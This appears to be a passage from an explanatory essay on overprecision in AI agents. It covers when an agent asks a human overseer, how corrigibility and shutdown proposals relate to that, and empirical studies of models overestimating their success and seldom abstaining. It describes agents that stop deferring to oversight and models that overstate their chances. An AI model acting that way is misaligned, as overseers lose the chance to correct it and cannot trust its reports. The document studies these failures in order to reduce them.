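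Overprecision makes Yudkowsky's point more pressing. The range of −10 to 90 gives some probability to both good and bad outcomes, as Russell requires, but an agent that trusts it expects to gain only 0.5 from asking, so it won't ask if doing so lowers the payoff by 5. The real gain may be 9. An overprecise agent therefore stops asking too early, and then no longer gets the answers that would reveal its mistake. Correcting the range makes it stop later, but an agent that keeps learning will still stop eventually. Whether this is dangerous depends mostly on how wrong the agent might be about human preferences by then, and Russell and Yudkowsky disagree about that.

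Some researchers want agents to obey regardless of how uncertain they are. The philosopher Elliott Thornley proposes giving agents incomplete preferences, so that they have no preference between a shorter and a longer run. Benavoli and colleagues would give shutdown instructions absolute priority, so that no amount of success at a task could make up for ignoring one. If either design worked, it would also protect people from an overprecise agent, because the width of its estimates would not affect whether it stopped. But the agent would still need a separate rule for when to ask.

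### When to trust someone else's judgement

The overseer's reliability has so far been a single error rate, but many overseers also have credences of their own. Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues (2021), in *Deference Done Better*, propose that you defer to somebody's opinions if, for any decision, you would rather choose by their probabilities than by your own. The choice still aims at your goals. They prove that this holds exactly when you meet a condition they call Total Trust:

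E(X | their estimate of X is at least t) ≥ t,

for every quantity X and every number t. If you learn that their estimate is high, yours should be high as well. The condition is also equivalent to expecting their estimates to be more accurate than yours on every reasonable measure of accuracy.

Total Trust is less demanding than adopting an expert's exact credence, as van Fraassen's Reflection principle required you to do with your future self's. Suppose you think a and b are equally likely. You know that if a is true, an expert will be 90% confident of a, and that if b is true, the expert will be 80% confident of b. Hearing that the expert is 90% confident of a would make you certain of a, so you wouldn't adopt the expert's credence. But you should still let the expert bet for you. An expert who gave only 20% to whichever was true would fail the condition, and you would do better to choose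 for yourself.

Trust can be limited to one subject. For a yes-or-no question such as whether it will rain, trusting a forecaster means that, for any t, your credence should be at least t when theirs is t or more, and at most t when theirs is t or less.

An overconfident forecaster can meet this condition. In an example adapted from Dorst and colleagues, there are four equally likely cases. In two of them the forecaster is certain, once of rain and once of a dry day, and is right both times. In the other two the forecaster gives a 60% chance of rain, but it rains in only one, so the true chance is 50%. Even so, it rains in two thirds of the cases in which the forecaster says 60% or more, and in one third of those in which the forecaster says 60% or less. Someone with a credence of 50% in rain should therefore still let this forecaster decide.

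With more serious overconfidence, the condition no longer holds. Suppose the forecaster says 90% half the time and 10% the other half, but it rains 70% of the time after the first forecast and 30% after the second. If an action is worthwhile only when the chance of rain is above 50%, you should let the forecaster decide. But if the chance must be above 80%, the forecaster will act after saying 90%, when the real chance is only 70%, and will lose on average. You would rightly not have acted. An overconfident overseer is therefore most useful when the two possible mistakes are about equally bad, and least useful when one is much worse than the other.

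### An overseer who is also overconfident

Suppose an agent's estimate of an action's worth is normal, with a mean of 40 and a standard deviation corrected from 20 to 40. The overseer forms an independent estimate, whose errors also have a standard deviation of 40, and combines it with the agent's forecast. It approves the action if the combined estimate is positive.

| Overseer | Approves if own estimate is above | Gain from asking |
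|---|---|---|
| Knows the exact worth | 0 | 3.3 |
| Knows how large their errors are | −40 | 1.0 |
| Thinks their errors are half as large | −10 | 0.1 |
| Ignores the agent's forecast | 0 | −0.8 |
| Believes the agent's stated spread of 20 | −160 | 0.01 |

An overseer who is as overprecise as the agent provides only a tenth of the benefit of a well-calibrated one with the same information. They reject too many good proposals because of their mistaken impressions. An overseer who ignores the agent's forecast does more harm than good.

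The result in the last row has a different cause. The overseer judges their own errors correctly but believes the agent's narrow range, so they approve almost everything. The agent's overprecision therefore makes their approval nearly useless as a check. The agent should report its corrected range along with its proposal.

If the agent has a record of the overseer's past decisions, it can also treat the overseer's opinion as evidence and use the record to correct it, as it does with its own first estimates. This makes better use of what both of them know. But the agent is then making the final decision again, which is risky if it has misjudged which of them is less reliable.

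### Always asking, or asking below a threshold

An agent that always asks doesn't need to know how reliable its estimates are. It may waste a lot of the overseer's time, though. The alternative is to ask only when the expected gain exceeds the cost. With a range of half-width h, the agent should ask when the action's mean worth is below

h − 2√(ch).

Suppose an agent makes many proposals whose mean worth is spread evenly between 0 and 100. It always states a half-width of 50, but its record implies 100. If asking the overseer reduces the gain by 5, the agent should ask about proposals whose mean worth is below 55. If it relied on its stated half-width, it would ask only below 18. The table shows each rule's average gain per proposal over never asking, assuming a perfect overseer.

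| Cost of asking | Always ask | Threshold from stated range | Threshold from corrected range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.3 | 5.8 | 7.5 |
| 5 | 3.3 | 2.9 | 4.8 |
| 10 | −1.7 | 0.7 | 2.5 |

The corrected threshold does best at every cost of asking. Always asking does almost as well when that cost is low, and it requires no record. It also beats the uncorrected threshold at costs of 1 and 5, so an agent that knows it is overprecise, but not by how much, may do best to ask every time if the cost is fairly low.

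A rough estimate of the widening factor is usually good enough. If the true factor is 2 and the cost is 5, an agent that uses 1.4 gains 4.2, while one that uses 3.4 asks about everything and gains 3.3. Both do better than an agent that trusts its stated range.

Because the overseer makes mistakes, the agent has less reason to ask about proposals that are very likely to be good. If a proposal is worth 90 on average and the overseer is wrong one time in ten, asking loses about 9 through mistakes and saves only 0.25 by stopping bad outcomes. Asking can still be better if some bad outcomes are far worse than the corrected range allows. Neth stresses that a single failure to defer could be catastrophic when an action can't be undone. A record of ordinary errors provides little evidence about such cases, so the agent should ask about irreversible actions even when their expected worth is above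 the threshold.

A threshold also limits what the agent can learn about its errors. If it learns about them mainly from the overseer's answers, it gets no such evidence about the proposals it feels surest of, even though overprecision would do the most to stop it from asking about those. The agent could also submit a small random share of these proposals. If each question adds a loss of 5, asking about one in twenty would add an average loss of 0.25 per proposal.

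## What do AI systems do with evidence of their own overconfidence?

An agent can correct its estimates, or ask an overseer more often, only if it uses its track record. Several research groups have tested whether language models do this. They ask a model how likely it is to succeed at a task, or let it decline to answer a question, and compare its response with the outcome.

### Predictions of success

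In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave three coding agents 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a collection of repairs to large software projects. After an agent wrote a fix, a second copy of the same model reviewed it and estimated the chance that the fix worked.

| Model | Predicted success | Actual success |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | 35% |
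| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% |

Smaller models can be more overconfident. *Blind Spots* (Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary, October 2026) compared the frontier model GLM-5.2 with two small models on tasks that an agent carries out by typing commands. On the easier of two benchmarks, predicted success exceeded actual success by 13 percentage points for GLM-5.2, 22 for Tmax-9B and 38 for Qwen3.5-9B. On the harder one, the gaps were 15, 24 and 41 points. All three models lowered their predictions for the harder tasks, but by less than their success rates fell. On one task, GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.5-9B both predicted an 88% chance of success, but GLM-5.2 solved it in 26 of 32 attempts and Qwen3.5-9B in none.

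A stronger model was even more overconfident on a much harder task. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra pick 100 conjectures from geometric analysis, a branch of mathematics, that it thought it had at least an even chance of settling. Of these, 87 were clearly stated and still open. The model estimated its chance of settling each of the 87 at 61.7% on average, but it settled nine, or 10.3%. Some of this gap is probably the optimizer's curse, because the model picked the problems using its own estimates, which favors problems whose chances it overestimated.

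The estimates were still useful for ranking the conjectures. The model settled 4 of the 17 it had rated at 75% or more, and 5 of the other 70. In a random pair of one settled and one unsettled conjecture, the settled one had the higher estimate 71% of the time (an AUROC of 0.71), compared with 50% for guessing. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) similarly concludes that agents' confidence is useful for ranking but needs recalibration before anyone treats it as a probability.

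### Nine contracts

*Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) tests how models respond to a record of their own failures. Each model played a software contractor. In each of 512 trials, it saw nine Python tasks one at a time, stated its chance of success on each, and accepted or declined it. A correct solution earned $1 and an incorrect one cost $1. The model could still see the earlier contracts and the results of those it had accepted.

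The researchers used tasks that either all the original models could solve or none could. The 512 trials covered every possible sequence of nine solvable and unsolvable tasks, so half the contracts at each position were solvable. Accepting everything or declining everything would earn nothing on average. A model that could always tell the two kinds apart would accept half the contracts and earn 50 cents per offer. In general,

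average profit = ½ × (share of solvable tasks accepted − share of unsolvable tasks accepted).

Every model was still overconfident at the ninth contract. Claude Sonnet 3.5 had cut its acceptances to about half by the fifth contract, and its profits rose, but its stated confidence fell much less and it got no better at ranking tasks. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its confidence or its acceptances, and its profit stayed near zero. The other Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 also earned much more with experience, while the larger Claude Opus 4 did worse than every Sonnet model.

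Some remaining overconfidence is reasonable after such a short record. If an agent starts out 80% confident and trusts that figure as much as if it had already succeeded on eight of ten contracts, then after four successes and four failures it should still be (8 + 4) ÷ (10 + 8) = 67% confident. GPT-4.1's confidence did not change, which would be reasonable only if it had trusted its initial estimate much more than this.

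### Caution in place of recalibration

Recalibrating would have lowered Sonnet 3.5's stated probabilities to about 50% on average, and it could then have accepted every contract above 50%. Instead, it kept overstating its probabilities and turned down contracts that were favourable by its own figures.

Barkan and colleagues worked out how much confidence each model required before accepting. At a threshold p, the model is indifferent between accepting and declining:

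p × (value of gaining a dollar) = (1 − p) × (harm of losing a dollar).

For example, a threshold of 80% would mean that losing a dollar counts four times as much as gaining one. All the models were averse to risk, and their decisions closely followed thresholds of this kind, so they acted fairly rationally on estimates that were too high.

Caution can make up for overconfidence as long as the stakes stay the same. Suppose a model is deciding which contracts to accept, and it succeeds half the time when it gives an 80% chance of success, and more often when it gives a higher chance. If it accepts only contracts it rates above 80%, it chooses the same ones it would if it corrected its estimates and accepted those above 50%.

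The two methods give different results when the payoffs change. Suppose a contract pays $4 for success and still costs $1 for failure, and the model succeeds 30% of the time when it states 45%. If the model corrects its estimate, its expected gain is 0.3 × 4 − 0.7 × 1 = 0.5 dollars, so it accepts. If it instead keeps the 45% and multiplies losses by four, it compares 0.45 × 4 = 1.8 with 0.55 × 4 = 2.2 and declines. The stated 45% would also mislead an overseer deciding whether to let the model try.

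Sonnet 3.5 may not have become more cautious during the trials. Barkan and colleagues think the models were risk-averse throughout, so a modest fall in confidence was enough to push many contracts below the high threshold for accepting them. Their analysis grouped decisions by the model's profit so far, not by their order, so the threshold may have risen as well.

The models were also instructed to decline any contract they weren't confident about and told that failing an accepted contract was a sign of overconfidence. The experiment therefore doesn't show what a model would do with the record alone. The models never learned whether they could have solved the tasks they declined, so the more cautious ones collected less evidence about their abilities.

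*Metacognition in LLMs* (Liu, Gani and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on models' self-assessment, reports that models' predictions of their own success seldom lead them to change strategy. It also cites a study in which people could adjust their confidence after seeing how they had performed, but models struggled to. However, the finance chiefs barely widened their ranges after a miss, which suggests that people don't always do much better.

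### Doubt during a task

An agent also gets evidence about its chances of success while it works. Barkan and colleagues asked ten OpenAI and Anthropic models to re-estimate their chances after every action on 499 software repairs. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they went on, and only GPT-4o became much less overconfident. Models that reasoned at length before acting did no better than the others.

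Kaddour and colleagues found the opposite trend. Three quarters of the way through a task, the average estimated chance of success had fallen to 67% for Gemini 3 Pro, 47% for GPT-5.2-Codex and 17% for Claude Opus 4.5, which was now underconfident. The falling estimates were closer to the actual success rate for most of the task. But they fell by similar amounts in successful and failed attempts, so they gave little indication of which attempts to stop.

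The two studies may differ because of who made the estimates. Barkan and colleagues asked the agent doing the work, while Kaddour and colleagues asked a separate copy that read the work so far. *Uncertainty Decomposition* suggests that agents tend to justify actions they have committed to. This can't be the whole explanation, because in *EmbodiedMonitor* (2026) eight models controlling agents in a physical environment lowered their forecasts of their own results as they worked. Confidence can fall and still be far too high. *Last Step Matters* (2026) reports that halfway through long tasks, average confidence was 77% but the success rate was 31%.

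Kaddour and colleagues also tried telling the reviewer to look for bugs, which lowered its average estimates by up to 15 points. For GPT-5.2-Codex, estimates fell by 11 points on fixes that worked and 12 on fixes that failed, so the reviewer became more pessimistic without getting better at telling them apart. Platt scaling, which fits a curve from stated confidence to actual success, corrected this model's original estimates far better. It reduced the calibration error, the average gap between confidence and success rate among predictions with similar confidence, to 0.01, compared with 0.30 for the bug-finding prompt. For Claude Opus 4.5, estimates fell by 16 points on failed fixes and 8 on working ones, which suggests that the reviewer was finding real faults, but with only 100 tasks, this difference could be due to chance.

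### Whether low confidence leads a model to abstain

A model with a well-calibrated estimate still has to act on it. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) let models answer or abstain, with 1 point for a correct answer, none for abstaining and a penalty λ for a wrong answer. A model with confidence c should answer only if c − (1 − c) × λ is at least zero, which means

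c ≥ λ ÷ (1 + λ).

The confidence threshold for answering is 50% when the penalty for a wrong answer is 1, 91% when it is 10, and 99% when it is 100. The models answered almost every question at every penalty, and their stated confidence stayed about the same. Telling them to use their confidence to decide whether to answer made almost no difference.

The table shows four of the ten models on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions, at penalties of 10 or more. Scores are scaled by the penalty, so always abstaining scores 0 and getting every answer wrong scores close to −1. In the last column, the researchers applied the threshold themselves to the model's stated confidence.

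| Model | Average confidence | Decisions that fit its confidence | Score from its own decisions | Score with the threshold imposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano | 51% | 19% | −0.69 | −0.00 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, thinking | 76% | 12% | −0.61 | −0.03 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 89% | 40% | −0.52 | −0.17 |
| Qwen3-Next, thinking | 94% | 49% | −0.79 | −0.37 |

GPT-5 nano's main problem was its decisions. Its confidence averaged only about 50%, but it answered anyway, and making it answer only when its confidence met the threshold removed nearly all its losses. Qwen3-Next was so confident that about half its decisions were consistent with its confidence, and imposing the threshold still left a large loss. All ten models scored below zero even with the threshold, because their confidence was too high. An overconfident agent may therefore need both better estimates and a better way of using them.

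In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) reached a more favourable conclusion with GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, DeepSeek 671B and Qwen 80B. They first had each model answer 1,000 multiple-choice questions without letting it abstain, and measured its confidence from the probabilities it gave to the possible answers. Then they asked the same questions and allowed it to abstain. GPT-4o abstained 57% of the time, mostly on questions where its confidence had been low. Its accuracy on the questions it did answer rose from 64% to 69%.

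The researchers also changed Gemma's confidence directly. They calculated the difference between its internal activity on confident and unconfident answers, then added or subtracted that difference while the model worked. Gemma abstained on 67% of questions at the largest reduction in confidence they tested, and on 7% when they increased its confidence. In a final test, they told the models to abstain when their confidence was below a stated level, and the models abstained more as that level rose.

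| | Wang and colleagues | Kumaran and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | Expert, graduate-level science and school mathematics | Short factual questions with four options |
| What the prompt varied | Penalty for a wrong answer | Confidence needed to answer |
| How to abstain | Decline to answer | Choose option 5 |
| Measure of confidence | The model's stated figure | Mainly answer probabilities, after correction on other questions |

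A model with a fixed confidence threshold could produce both main results, because it would abstain more on questions it found uncertain, as GPT-4o did, but would not adjust to a change in the penalty. A fixed threshold would also explain why decisions fitted stated confidence so well in the contract experiment, where the stakes never changed. The models in Wang and colleagues' study also had to work out the right threshold from the penalty, while Kumaran and colleagues supplied it.

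The wording of the prompt also mattered a lot. Kumaran and colleagues' free-choice prompt warned that some questions might have no correct answer and recommended being "safe". Gemma rarely abstained under their original threshold prompt, so they tried 20 paraphrases and used the one that worked best. They left out Llama 3.1 70B because it abstained on only 4% of questions. Their study shows that confidence can control abstention in some models with a suitable prompt, but it gives little evidence of how often this happens without one.

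In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, Moon (2026) separated the effect of wording from that of stakes by testing 12 versions of four small open models (OLMo 3, OLMo 2, Tulu 3 and SmolLM3) at different stages of training. With a confidence threshold of 75%, the models abstained 20% of the time on average. Adding one line that told them to reply only with an answer or "I abstain" raised this to 91%. But with that line in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% lowered abstention by 0.8 percentage points, although a higher threshold should never reduce abstention. The models barely responded to the threshold even when Moon told them the probability that their answer was correct, so having to estimate that probability can't be the only obstacle.

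Larger models seem to respond somewhat better. Moon reports that in earlier work, four frontier models abstained more as the threshold rose, although at thresholds of 75% and 90% they still scored worse than a model that always abstained. In Kumaran and colleagues' study, GPT-4o abstained on 47% of questions when told to answer if it was more than 10% confident. It should have answered every question, because even a random guess among four options is right 25% of the time.

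How often a model abstains can also have little to do with how much it knows. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026), GPT-4o and Qwen 3 235B answered about 64% and 65% of a set of factual questions correctly. When they could abstain, GPT-4o did so on 72% of questions and Qwen on 9%.

### Training and correcting the estimate

Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, trained agents to state better estimates. The model states its confidence c at every step. When the attempt ends, the outcome Y is 1 for success and 0 for failure, and each step earns

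reward = 1 − (c − Y)².

If the true chance of success is p, the expected reward is

1 − p × (1 − p) − (c − p)²,

which is highest when c equals p. At a true chance of 20%, stating 50% earns 0.75 on average and stating 20% earns 0.84. The model also earns rewards for completing the task, so it has no reason to fail on purpose to make its predictions come true.

Hathidara trained Qwen2.5-7B on simulated household tasks with four versions of this reward. Calibration error fell from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12. Much of the improvement came from learning that success was rare. Average confidence fell from 48% to between 8% and 16%, while only 6% of steps belonged to successful attempts. A model that always stated 6% would have almost no calibration error, but its estimates would be useless for choosing between tasks.

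The training also improved the ranking of individual steps. Among the 10% of early steps with the highest confidence, the share that led to success rose from 49% to between 56% and 66%. The agent still completed about 20% of its tasks, and it got no better at telling a good attempt from a bad one at the same task. A separate program could use the improved estimates to decide when to let the agent continue, but Hathidara didn't train the agent itself to stop or ask for help.

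Other methods correct an agent's confidence from outside, without changing the agent. Zhang, Xiong and Wu (2026), in *Agentic Confidence Calibration*, took the probabilities that a model had assigned to each word it wrote during a task and summarised them in 48 numbers, such as how its confidence changed between steps. They then fitted a simple statistical model to predict from these numbers whether the agent had succeeded. They tested this method on agents built from GPT-4.1, GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3.1 and other models. On Humanity's Last Exam, it reduced the calibration error from 0.656 for stated confidence to 0.031. The AUROC rose only from 61% to 64%, so the correction fixed the average level of confidence but added little information about which answers were right. On easier factual questions, the AUROC rose from 66% to 75%.

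A model's stated confidence can also differ from its internal uncertainty. Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, train models to state confidence that matches how often they give the same answer. This gives users a more honest report, but a model that consistently gives the same wrong answer can still be overconfident.

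Training the decision directly has been harder. Moon trained OLMo 3 7B to answer or abstain according to a stated threshold, but the model didn't consistently follow thresholds it hadn't been trained on. Adding one line to the prompt stopped it from abstaining. A version trained on four thresholds instead of two answered less often as the threshold rose, but its choices still disagreed too often with the rule used to train it.

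Moon also tried correcting the estimate and taking the decision away from the model. Moon asked the model whether its answer was right, recalibrated the probability it gave to "yes", and accepted the answer only if the result was above the threshold, so raising the threshold could never increase the number of answers. When the correction was fitted to the same questions it was tested on, this method clearly beat letting the model choose between answering and "I abstain" at a threshold of 50%. But when Moon fitted the correction to one set of trivia questions and used it on another, the method did worse than the model's own choices at a threshold of 75%. An outside rule can therefore improve both the estimate and the decision, as long as it is fitted to data from similar tasks.
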